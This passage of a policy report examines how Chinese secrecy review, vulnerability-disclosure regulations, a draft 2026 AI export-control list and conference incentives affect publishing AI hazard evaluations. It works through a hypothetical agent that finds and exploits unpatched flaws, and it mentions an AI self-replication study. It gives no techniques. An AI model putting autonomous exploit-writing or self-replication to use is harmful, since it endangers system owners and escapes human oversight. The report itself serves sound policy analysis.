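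All this, along with the number of papers, supports the view that openly funded AI work passes as a formality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Academic and social dual-dimension assessment of preprint impact*, counted 2,763 arXiv preprints from Tsinghua in 2024, or about 11 every working day. Fudan had 1,241. Even Beihang, an aerospace university with extensive defence work, had 744. A secrecy office could hardly read that many papers closely, and it would have no reason to for most of them, which are on subjects such as mathematics and astronomy. At least one Chinese article, *情報視角下科技论文数据泄露风险的研判、规避与阻断*, finds the present checks too loose. It warns that foreign intelligence agencies gather information from scientific papers, and urges journals to check more closely for data leaks.

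A secrecy review that approves almost every paper can still affect the few that matter most here. An office might approve 2,700 papers without reading them and stop the one with "cyberattack" in its title. Researchers who know this could choose a milder title or a different subject. The number of preprints can't rule out either effect. Still, the published papers fit the view that the review is a formality better than the view that it is a strict filter, at least for civilian grants. Secrecy probably has its main effect earlier, when a ministry decides to fund the work as a classified project and no public paper is planned.

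### The American comparison

The United States also classifies research, but a university scientist with open funding normally doesn't need a secrecy stamp. Under a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, the government was to control federally funded basic research by classifying it, and to leave unclassified work unrestricted as far as possible. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, barred officials from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security.

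American pre-publication review mainly covers people who have agreed to it, such as intelligence officers and others with access to classified information. Some defence contracts also require approval before release. Other work can generally be published without review. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the law can treat as secret from the moment someone creates it, even without government funding.

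The second version of the hacking test would therefore probably go unpublished in either country if a security agency paid for it. The first version would need the university's approval before publication in China, but usually not in the United States.

The American government has also tried to influence openly funded papers without classifying them. In December 2011, its biosecurity advisers publicly recommended that two journals leave out details from studies of bird flu. Scientists argued about the request for months, and the advisers changed their minds in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. Both papers came out that year with their methods included.

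## Rules on vulnerabilities, pathogens and technology exports

A paper that passes its secrecy review can still break other Chinese rules, which limit who may learn of a software flaw, how biologists handle dangerous organisms, and which technologies may leave the country. Officials didn't write these rules for hazard evaluations, so evaluators have to work out how each one applies to a set of questions, an agent or a transcript. An agent that finds software flaws is the hardest case, because it falls under both the vulnerability rules and a new proposal on exports.

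### Reporting and publishing software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a product do something its makers didn't intend. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch is the repair. Until a patch exists, anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it, and the product's owners can do little to stop them.

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its own product must check it immediately, report it to the industry ministry within two days, and repair it promptly. The report covers the product, the affected versions, and the nature and likely effects of the flaw. The industry ministry passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security's information centre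 and the national cybersecurity emergency team. If the flaw is in a component that someone else made, the vendor must also tell the component's maker.

A university researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product has no two-day deadline. The regulations only encourage such people to tell the vendor. They are much stricter about what the researcher does next:

- The researcher may not publish the flaw before the vendor has a patch. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must discuss it with the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries, which assess the case first.
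- Details of flaws in systems that an operator is currently using must stay private.
- Nobody may publish or supply programs made specially to exploit flaws and endanger networks.
- Nobody may give an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or person, except the product's own maker.
- Anyone who publishes a flaw must publish the patch or other protective measures at the same time.

The regulations also ban exaggerating a flaw's danger, and require the police ministry's consent for publication during major national events.

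A hacking test built from old, patched flaws causes few problems under these rules. Most of PACEbench, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test, uses such flaws. But when models have to find new flaws, each success produces a transcript containing an undisclosed one. The researchers can't send that transcript to a co-author in London until the flaw is public. They would also be unwise to submit a paper with the details to a foreign conference, because its reviewers are foreign persons too.

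The problem can start during the test itself, because Chinese groups often test American models that run on their developers' computers. If such a model finds a flaw, the details are on the American company's servers before the Chinese researchers have read them. The regulations don't specify whether this counts as giving the flaw to a foreign organisation. A strict official could decide that it does, although there is no known case of such enforcement. A cautious group could use only downloadable models for this part of a test, but it would then learn nothing about those American models.

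The ban on exploit programs depends largely on the word "specially". An agent that only reads code and reports suspicious lines should fall outside the ban, one that can only break into computers probably doesn't, and most agents in hacking evaluations are somewhere in between. The Cybersecurity Law contains a similar ban, and the criminal law allows up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases of supplying tools for breaking into computers. A university would therefore have a good reason to withhold part of its agent code even if nobody considered it secret.

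Foreign critics worry more about the requirement to report flaws to the government within two days than about the limits on publication. In 2022 the American government's Cyber Safety Review Board warned that the rules could tell the Chinese government about serious flaws before vendors had repaired them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council that information from these reports reaches bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the hackers could also have improved on their own. In any case, the state may still know about a flaw that a Chinese group withholds from the public.

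### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known case under the regulations came less than three months after they took effect. Log4j is a free program that records events inside other software, and a huge number of products contain it. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. The flaw became public on 9 December, before most users had installed a patch, and attackers around the world began exploiting it.

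The industry ministry said it learned of the flaw the same day from cybersecurity organisations. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw in time. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had followed normal industry practice by telling Apache, and hadn't at first realised how serious the flaw was.

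Alibaba Cloud's report to Apache was legal, because the regulations let anyone report a flaw to the product's maker, including a foreign one. The ministry objected because the company had not also reported the flaw to it. It is debatable whether the company had to. As the finder of a flaw in Apache's product, it was only encouraged to report. But it also sells products that use Log4j, which arguably made it a vendor with a two-day deadline. The ministry suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine, so it did not have to settle the question.

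Alibaba Cloud's punishment was mild but very public, and the company had done what security researchers everywhere recommend. A Chinese university that finds a flaw in foreign software now has an obvious reason to tell the ministry as well as the software's maker, even though the regulations don't require it. Alibaba Cloud was punished for not reporting the flaw to the ministry, so the case isn't evidence that officials punish publication.

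### What the biosecurity rules ask of authors

The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, mostly concerns laboratories, organisms and samples. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. The law also bans spreading false biosecurity information and restricts sending data on Chinese human genetic resources abroad. It requires ministries to list organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used for biological weapons or terrorism.

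The law has no procedure for checking papers for dangerous methods. A group that writes multiple-choice questions on virology handles no viruses, so it doesn't seem to need approval under the law's risk system. That would change if the group tested whether novices could carry out real laboratory procedures with a chatbot's help, because the law would apply to those procedures.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists deal with publication more directly. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them in 2021. One of the ten principles is that scientists should consider how others could misuse published findings, and weigh the benefits of sharing against the harm. Another is that they should assess risks throughout the research, which for an evaluator would mean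 deciding what to release before writing the questions.

The guidelines are voluntary, and they don't specify which details to remove, who decides, or what happens to an author who ignores them. An evaluator could cite them to justify either filtering a set of questions, as WMDP did, or sharing it only with vetted users. They help an author justify withholding something more than they help an official stop publication.

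### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The catalogue prohibits the export of some technologies under any circumstances and restricts others, which can be exported only after a review under other laws, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the July 2025 version.

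The proposal would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. The commerce ministry told reporters that the prohibited technologies include "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation" and the restricted ones include AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. It said it was concerned that tools for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to get around China's security defences, and that non-state groups could acquire them.

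The annex to the announcement contains the individual entries. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the magazine writer Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), and *Beijing's Turn*, from the small news site Token Runner (2026), both describe the annex's main thresholds. Neither gives a threshold for the two cyber entries, although the ministry says most entries have one.

| Draft AI entry | What brings a technology within it | Proposed treatment |
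|---|---|---|
| Malicious-code generation and mutation | AI drives it | Prohibited |
| Vulnerability discovery | AI assists it | Restricted |
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Any size | Prohibited |
| Models offered as a service after training on "important data" | Any size | Restricted |
| The most advanced models | 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
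| Advanced agents | For example, planning a task of 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 agents, or using 200 tools, each with minimum success rates | Restricted |
| Advanced agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | The same performance as above | Prohibited |
| AI chip design | 14-nanometre manufacturing or better, or advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator cards | Restricted |

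A hacking agent could fall under the general agent entry as well as one of the cyber entries. According to Rong, the planning threshold is at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on each step. If failures are independent and the agent can't retry, an agent that succeeds on 90% of steps completes all 20 only about 12% of the time. An agent can therefore meet the threshold for export controls and still fail most 20-step tasks.

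Foreign customers can keep using Chinese models through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers). The ministry doesn't count this as exporting a model, because the technology stays in China, but it does count installing a restricted model on computers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes discussions in July between officials and companies about whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models altogether, which would have been stricter than the draft.

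Two provisions matter most to researchers. The controls do not cover AI technology that has already entered the public domain "through open-source release, academic papers and other means". The ministry also promises automatic licences and similar conveniences for AI technology exported through open-source release, so that the technology can basically leave the country as soon as the exporter has applied, as Xinhua also reported. Joint research that uses foreign resources gets the same treatment.

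The ministry proposes to prohibit exports of certain technologies for pathogenic microorganisms, to protect public health and biosecurity. The announcement's main text doesn't exclude published work from this entry. That exclusion appears directly after the AI fields, and the next sentence, on biomedicine, contains only a concession for licensing deals. Most evaluations should be unaffected, because written questions about pathogens are very different from a laboratory technology. A detailed transcript of successful troubleshooting is more similar to one, and evaluators couldn't safely assume that earlier publication exempts it.

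### The part already in force

The catalogue entries are a draft, and the ministries accepted comments on it until 15 November. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on 28 October. But exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

Registration applies when an exporter in China transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. The exporter submits the names of both parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October.

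An exporter that registers can go ahead once it has given the ministry the information, without needing permission, so for now even the technologies in the "prohibited" part of the draft are subject only to registration under this announcement. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and foreign licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), an explainer from an account tied to state television, reports that DeepSeek also registered and that both companies then completed their releases. That took a week at most. But these were prominent companies releasing general models, so a university may not be able to infer much from their experience about how the ministry would treat a hacking agent.

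In 2020 the ministries added "information countermeasure technology" to the restricted list. Its control points appear to include finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, with or without AI. Read literally, the entry may mean that Chinese universities have needed a licence since then to give such tools to foreigners. Yet Chinese groups still publish papers and free programs for finding flaws automatically. Either officials don't regard academic publication as an export or they haven't enforced the rule against it.

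### Is publication an export?

China's technology trade regulations define an export as a transfer out of the country through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. A free paper does not clearly fit any of these categories, because its author isn't selling anything and has no particular recipient in mind.

Open-sourcing code looks more like an export, since the code's licence lets people abroad use it. The ministry evidently agrees, because it lists open-sourcing among the forms of "technology export" that get automatic licences, which would be pointless for something that wasn't an export. MiniMax's registration also suggests that open-sourcing is an export. Token Runner likewise concludes that the draft covers new open-source releases and excludes only existing ones.

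The exclusion covers technology that papers have "already" made public, but the announcement doesn't specify whether publishing a technology for the first time requires a licence. Common practice since 2020 suggests it doesn't. Otherwise, every paper on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that a foreigner might read would need a licence, and it would be odd for the ministry to introduce such a large change without mentioning it.

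If a paper may be published, publication puts what it discloses into the public domain. The agent code also contains prompts, tools and hundreds of small decisions that make the method work. If unpublished, that code probably remains a restricted technology, although the phrase "and other means" is vague enough for an author to argue otherwise.

### Can anyone open-source a prohibited technology?

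A promise of automatic licensing probably wouldn't be enough, because Chinese law provides no licences for prohibited technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones. If open-sourcing counts as an export, a Chinese group couldn't post a tool for generating malicious code once the draft became law.

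The wording leaves some room for the other view. In biomedicine, the ministry expressly limits automatic licences for emergencies and joint research to restricted technologies. For AI, it promises automatic licences for "open-sourcing AI technologies" with no such limit. A university's lawyer could argue that these licences therefore cover prohibited technologies too, but the difference is more likely due to loose drafting than to a deliberate decision to let people give away attack tools that they may not sell.

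If first publication in an academic paper doesn't count as an export, a paper could still explain a prohibited technique in full, and the exclusion would then mean the catalogue no longer covered that technique. The ministry could close this gap by adding a sentence to the final version. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the companies that raised concerns about an earlier draft now care more about whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

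### Does the exclusion reward early publication?

A group that open-sources an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities gains little by doing so before the final catalogue is issued. If it releases the agent now, it has to register it. If it waits, it will need a licence, but the ministry has promised to grant these almost automatically, so waiting may add only one more form.

The incentive to publish early is much larger for malicious-code generation. A group that publishes before the final catalogue takes effect only has to register under Announcement No. 48, and can then say that its technology is already public. A group that holds its code back for further safety checks may never be able to publish it. The announcement sets no date by which technology must have become public to qualify, so careless groups have a reason to hurry.

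Several things weaken this incentive. The ban on exploit programs and the criminal law apply to code regardless of the export catalogue. The exclusion also protects only what a group has published, so a second version with a new technique would again fall under the controls. The ministries could also add a cut-off date. 16 October would be the natural choice, because nobody could then benefit from the exclusion by publishing in response to the announcement.

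The draft treats large models differently if their weights are public. Rong notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten, is exempt from the controls because its weights are freely available, whereas Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0, with more than 2 trillion parameters, is not. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public since August. PACEbench was also on GitHub long before the announcement, so the material released there should be exempt.

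The draft also favours full release over gated access, which is strange for a rule meant to control dangerous technology. A Chinese laboratory that lends a restricted agent to one vetted tester in Britain is licensing the technology for use abroad, so it needs an ordinary export licence unless the work qualifies as joint research. The technology trade regulations allow officials 30 working days for a first approval and 15 more to issue the licence. If the laboratory releases the agent to everyone, it gets an automatic licence. Extending automatic licences to cover vetted safety testers would remove the anomaly.

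### One agent, three flaws and a paper

Suppose that in December 2026 a university team has an agent that searches programs for vulnerabilities. One part of the code finds flaws, and another writes exploits to prove they are real. The agent has found three unpatched flaws: one in a Chinese company's router, one in a free software library that a foundation abroad maintains, and one in a security camera whose maker has gone out of business. The team has also written a paper, and its secrecy office has approved everything.

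| Artefact | Vulnerability rules | Export rules now | If the draft becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that finds flaws | Publication allowed, if the code isn't specially made for attacks | Register before open-sourcing | Restricted, with a near-automatic licence for open-sourcing |
| Code that writes exploits | Publication probably banned | Register, if publication is legal at all | Prohibited, if it counts as malicious-code generation |
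| Router flaw | Publish only with the patch, or after the ministries' assessment | Probably not a listed technology | Probably unaffected |
| Library flaw | As above; the foreign foundation may have the details, others abroad may not | Probably not a listed technology | Probably unaffected |
| Camera flaw | The ministries must assess it first | Probably not a listed technology | Probably unaffected |
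| Paper | Method and scores allowed; details of the flaws must wait | Probably not an export | Exempt once public; first publication not addressed |

The table assumes that a flaw isn't itself a technology for finding flaws. That seems right, since the draft entry covers discovery and a flaw is the result of discovery. The table also leaves aside the 2020 entry, which would require a licence today if officials began to apply it to free code.

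The team first tells the router's maker, which then has two days to report the flaw to the industry ministry. The team may also tell the foundation. The two-day rule applies to vendors in China, so the foundation doesn't have to report to the ministry, but after the Log4j case the team may well report the flaw itself. The ministry could then know about the flaw weeks before users have a patch.

Nobody can patch the camera. The regulations require a discussion with the vendor before early publication, but they don't say what to do when there is no vendor. The team can ask the two ministries for an assessment and suggest that owners disconnect the camera. If the ministries don't answer, the flaw may stay unpublished for as long as anyone uses the product, which leaves owners exposed without knowing it.

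The team can still meet a conference deadline by submitting the method, the scores and the statement that the agent found three new flaws, without naming the products. It adds the details once patches exist. Leaving out the product names makes the claim harder for reviewers to check, but the team can also run the agent on old, published flaws and report those results in full.

The agent code is the hardest decision. The team could release the part that finds flaws and withhold the part that writes exploits, which would satisfy the vulnerability rules on most readings. But an agent that can't prove its findings produces many false alarms, so other researchers would get a much worse tool. The team could also include a check that confirms a flaw by making the faulty program crash harmlessly. Officials might accept this as part of vulnerability discovery, or they might regard any code that triggers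 a flaw as an exploit. Neither the 2021 regulations nor the ministry's account of the draft defines the boundary between the two.

If a laboratory in Singapore asked for the complete agent today, the team would have to register the transfer, and the ban on supplying exploit programs might still prevent it. Once the draft becomes law, the team would need a licence to export the part that finds flaws, and probably could not export the part that writes exploits at all. The team could instead run the agent on its own computers and let the laboratory use it through a website. The ministry has said that such access doesn't count as exporting a large model, but it has not said the same about a hacking agent. If the agent found a new flaw while the laboratory was using it, the team would also have given an undisclosed flaw to foreigners.

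### Guidance on open release, and the American rule

The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0 (September 2026), can't resolve these conflicts because it is guidance. Its advice on open release can't permit what the vulnerability regulations ban or replace a licence that the catalogue requires. Earlier versions warned that flaws in a foundation model spread to the systems that others build on it. That is a reason to test a model before releasing it, but it has little bearing on whether to release the test.

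American export law is clearer about first publication. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover most civilian and dual-use technology, generally don't control unclassified technology and software that have been made public without restrictions, and posting them online is enough. The exclusion also covers manuscripts submitted for publication to journals or conferences, including foreign ones, and a separate exclusion covers research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. Some encryption software and weapons data are exceptions. An American team could therefore normally post the code that finds flaws without asking or telling the government. It could also discuss the flaws with foreign colleagues, because the rules on intrusion software exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure. How long to wait for a patch is mostly a matter of custom. Google's Project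 Zero, for example, usually gives vendors 90 days. But if the team shares its code only with selected foreign laboratories, the code isn't public and the team may need a licence, so American law also makes full release simpler than gated access.

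## Why researchers post early and share code

Chinese researchers have to clear a secrecy review before they publish a hazard evaluation, but some still publish within weeks of the last test. Papers help them graduate, get hired and win promotion. Releasing a dataset or agent code helps much less, because the people who assess researchers mostly count papers.

### The list behind a Chinese computing career

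The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computer scientists, has ranked international conferences and journals since 2010, according to Xinhua. The preface to the 2012 edition of its list defines class A as a very small number of top venues, class B as famous and influential ones, and class C as others that researchers abroad recognise. Only full papers count, not posters or short demonstrations. CCF offered the list to universities as a reference for assessing academics.

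Universities have built the CCF ranking into their own rules. Peking University's list for its AI-related disciplines includes every CCF class A and B venue and adds a few more. Tsinghua University has a separate 2019 list, *TH CPL*, which its computing degree committee drew up for the research output it expects of students. A faculty page at Northeastern University in Shenyang labels *RegionCache* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, "CCF B". In *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, the Chinese technology site Leiphone directly links a paper's CCF class to promotion and performance reviews.

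The classes used to change slowly. When the China Computer Federation (CCF) revised the list in 2015, it spent a year on nominations, expert review and a secret ballot, and every venue in class A stayed there. The seventh edition, which NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)* (2026) dates to March, changed class A. According to *CCF评级AI方向整理*, an unofficial copy, IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, fell to class B, and ICLR entered class A. The older edition, which CCF's own website still seemed to show in August, did not list ICLR at all.

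ICLR also has a page for PACEbench, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test. That paper dates from October 2025, so its authors can hardly have chosen ICLR for its CCF class. They evidently found its reputation among AI researchers reason enough.

Chinese authors sent IJCAI more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of all submissions. IJCAI's *Review Process* gives 19 January as the deadline for full papers, about two months before the new edition downgraded the conference, so most of those authors probably thought they were submitting to a class A conference. Leiphone concluded that CCF's influence may be overestimated, but the submissions for 2027 will be a much better test of how much the classes matter.

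### What the 2020 reforms changed

Many Chinese universities used to pay cash for papers. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected the reward policies of 100 universities for their 2017 study *Publish or impoverish* and found payments of up to $165,000 for a single journal article. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop these payments. They also said universities shouldn't make degrees conditional on the number of papers in the Science Citation Index, a commercial database of journals. The science ministry wanted assessors to read a few "representative works" from each researcher instead.

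The reforms affected AI less than most subjects. They mainly targeted journal indexes, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the science ministry counted top conference papers among the high-quality work it wanted to encourage. Judging researchers by representative works also makes one famous paper worth more than ten obscure ones, which arguably gives a young researcher more reason to pick an alarming subject and publicise the result.

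Departments still asked for papers. Tsinghua dropped its university-wide publication requirement for doctoral students in 2019 but let each discipline set its own standard, and computing came up with TH-CPL. In a 2023 presentation, Shu Yu of Sichuan University's library told researchers that judging a paper by its journal was still the main method of assessment in China. Xinqu Zhang and Peng Wang, of the University of Hong Kong, interviewed scientists at three elite mainland universities for a study published in 2024. Some said the pressure to publish in leading journals had led them to commit misconduct. The interviewees were not AI safety researchers, and there seems to be no comparable study of people who write hazard evaluations.

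The State Council's August 2025 guidelines on the "AI Plus" initiative, a national plan to spread AI through the economy, encourage universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff achievements. If universities do this, agent code could count in its author's favour even without a paper. But the guidelines don't require it, and CCF's list has no class for code.

### Claiming a result while reviewers decide

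Authors don't like to wait for a conference's decision before posting a paper, because they can lose the claim to be first in the meantime. NeurIPS, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, set a deadline of 6 May 2026 for papers on evaluations and promised decisions by 24 September, twenty weeks later.

A preprint on arXiv prevents this, because arXiv puts a public date on every version. A rival can still publish the same idea, but everyone can see who published first. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints under their own names during review, even though reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote the paper. The ACL, the main association for research on language and computing, used to forbid preprints around its deadlines but dropped the ban in January 2024.

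Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University posted their first self-replication paper in December 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, its own self-replication test, in April 2025. If the Fudan group had submitted to NeurIPS in May 2025 and waited for the September decisions before publishing, it would have looked like a follower. The group said it published to warn the world, which is also a reason to post quickly, so the dates can't show whether being first or giving a warning mattered more.

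Rejection is another reason to post. IJCAI accepted 541 Chinese papers in 2026, or 13.3% of those submitted, so most authors finished the review without a publication. A preprint has no CCF class and counts for little in a formal assessment, but it keeps their claim to the work on record while they try another conference.

Early posting carries a risk for hazard evaluations that it doesn't carry for most papers. arXiv doesn't delete papers it has announced. Authors can withdraw a paper, but its earlier versions stay readable, so a group that notices a dangerous method in an appendix too late can't take it back. No conference reviewer will have had a chance to spot the problem before the paper was posted.

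### What NeurIPS and USENIX Security ask for

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers like these, called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026 and now Evaluations and Datasets. Authors must give reviewers access to new datasets at submission, without requiring them to contact the lead researcher, and must make the datasets public by the deadline for the final version. NeurIPS (2026) warns that it may remove papers whose authors don't. A Chinese group that follows these rules has to finish its secrecy review of the data by early May, before it knows whether the paper will be accepted.

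The rule for code depends on a paper's main contribution. If it is something others can run, such as a test environment, the authors must release the code at submission. If it is a finding, they may keep the code private as long as reviewers can follow the method. A group with a dangerous agent could therefore present its work as a study of what models can do and publish only the results, though it would lose some of the credit that comes from other laboratories using its test.

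NeurIPS allows two exceptions for data. Authors may keep a held-out set private to prevent contamination, but the public part has to be the main contribution. They may also use gated access if it is necessary for the public good, provided the procedure is quick, open to a large section of the public, and guaranteed for many years. NeurIPS calls this exceptional and gives medical data as the example. Its guidance on licences also allows stricter terms for ethically sensitive data, again with a medical example. NeurIPS doesn't mention weapons knowledge in either exception, though an author could argue that the public good covers it.

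Applying these data rules to tests that already exist shows how narrow they are.

| Material | How its makers released it | Would the 2026 NeurIPS track accept that? |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on hazardous knowledge | 122 questions private, the rest public | Yes, if the authors present the private part as a held-out set |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Vetted users only | Probably not, since few people qualify |
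| Redesigned protein sequences at IBBIS | A committee reviews each request | Arguable: the arrangement is built to last, but access is narrow |
| Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions | Scores only | No |

The virology test is the kind of evaluation whose questions most need protection, and its researchers would have the most trouble here. They could submit to the main NeurIPS track, which encourages but doesn't require sharing code and data. Its checklist also includes a question about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, and restricted access is an acceptable answer.

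USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, suits papers on hacking tests. CCF ranks it in class A, and Zhejiang University includes it on a 2026 list of conferences it recognises for undergraduates. Starting with its 2025 meeting, the conference has expected authors to share their artefacts by default. Every paper needs a section on open science and another on ethics, and authors must explain why they withhold anything. These rules suit hazardous material better than the NeurIPS data rules do, because an author can argue for withholding one file without setting up a system of gated access.

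Authors do sometimes hold material back, though nobody seems to have counted how often. AgentHarm, a 2024 test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, came partly from the UK AI Security Institute and appeared at ICLR. It published some of its tasks and kept others private, citing contamination as a reason. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, required people to fill in a form to get WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts from a paper in the NeurIPS datasets track. People who accept the terms generally get the file, so this is close to full release.

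The Shanghai laboratory's two risk reports fit the idea that venue rules affect what researchers release. They are technical reports, not conference papers, so no programme committee could ask for the data, and the laboratory released few files. PACEbench went through a conference, ICLR, and has a listing on GitHub. But ICLR doesn't require code, and PACEbench mostly uses flaws that were already public, so the laboratory may simply have found it easier to release.

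### Citations, state policy and being believed abroad

Papers posted early tend to get more citations. Sergey Feldman, Kyle Lo and Waleed Ammar compared computer science papers in 2018 and found that those on arXiv before acceptance got 65% more citations in the following year than those posted later. They tried to allow for other differences, but authors may post the papers they think are best sooner, so early posting probably doesn't cause the whole gap.

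Sharing a test also determines whether others use it. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI both ran WMDP and the CyBench hacking puzzles because they could download them. The Shanghai laboratory couldn't download the virology test. SecureBio, which helped write that test, loses potential users whenever it turns down an applicant or a laboratory doesn't bother to apply. A Chinese group that wants its own test to become a standard faces the same tradeoff between restricting access and gaining users.

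The state also wants more open source. The Five-Year Plan of 2021 encouraged companies to open their source code, the AI Plus guidelines call for more open models, tools and datasets, and the draft export rules would make licences for open-source AI nearly automatic. A laboratory that depends on municipal funding has reason to pay attention to these policies. But the policies aim to build an industry, and no Chinese hazard evaluation in the audit gives them as a reason for releasing anything.

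Chinese groups may also share files because foreigners would otherwise doubt their results. The Shanghai laboratory writes its reports in English and grades American models alongside Chinese ones, so it presumably wants foreign readers to trust the grades. Publishing the transcripts would be the easiest way to earn that trust, but the laboratory hasn't done so. Either it cares less about foreign doubts than suggested here, or it thinks a long report with many scores is convincing enough.

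### The 2026 dispute over NeurIPS

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a broad American sanctions database. The database includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Authors took this to mean that anyone in the database could no longer submit papers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) lists Huawei, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology among those under American sanctions of some kind.

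CCF responded on 25 March by asking Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list unless the organisers reversed the rule, *Guangming Daily* reported. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). In a *Statement* (2026) on 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology, China's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, ended its funding for scholars who wanted to attend. It also stopped accepting that year's NeurIPS papers as representative works in applications for its own projects.

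The organisers quickly backed down. They apologise on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page for linking to a tool that covered far more than the law required, and blame a misunderstanding between the NeurIPS Foundation and its lawyers. The corrected rule applies only to a narrower US Treasury list. Beihang and the Harbin institute have been on a different list, the Commerce Department's export list, so they should be able to submit.

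The threat from CCF could have hurt most, since losing class A would have cut the value of a NeurIPS paper at every university that uses the list. CCF had said it would remove NeurIPS only if the organisers didn't back down, and it doesn't seem to have done so, because NeurIPS is in class A in the unofficial copy of the new edition. The association's penalty is real but narrower. The association runs a well-known grant programme for young scientists, so the penalty matters to people early in their careers, but most research money comes from elsewhere. Under its statement, the association also still recognises the influence of a NeurIPS paper if the relevant Chinese society, presumably CCF for AI, has assessed it fairly.

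Chinese participation didn't stop. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reported on 2 December that Liu Tieyan was the first invited speaker from a mainland university or research institute. One famous speaker is weak evidence about thousands of ordinary authors, who had six weeks after CCF's appeal and before the deadline in which to send their papers elsewhere. Comparing Chinese submissions in 2025 and 2026 would give much better evidence.

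Chinese authors now have another venue at home. In July 2026 Shanghai hosted the first WAICA, an academic conference within the city's annual World AI Conference, chaired by Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Jin (2026), in *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文*, reported that it accepted 57 of 282 papers, eight of them from abroad. Tencent, MiniMax and several other companies agreed to count a student's first-author WAICA paper as a class A paper when they hire graduates and interns. The organisers say outside factors shouldn't sway scholarship, which sounds like a reference to the NeurIPS dispute, but Jin doesn't report that the dispute led to the conference.

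WAICA is still tiny; IJCAI got about fourteen times as many papers from China alone. If WAICA grows, its rules on data will matter to hazard evaluations, because a group that publishes there doesn't have to meet the NeurIPS requirement to make its questions public. The dispute could then make Chinese tests less open without any official asking for secrecy.

### Incentives in the West

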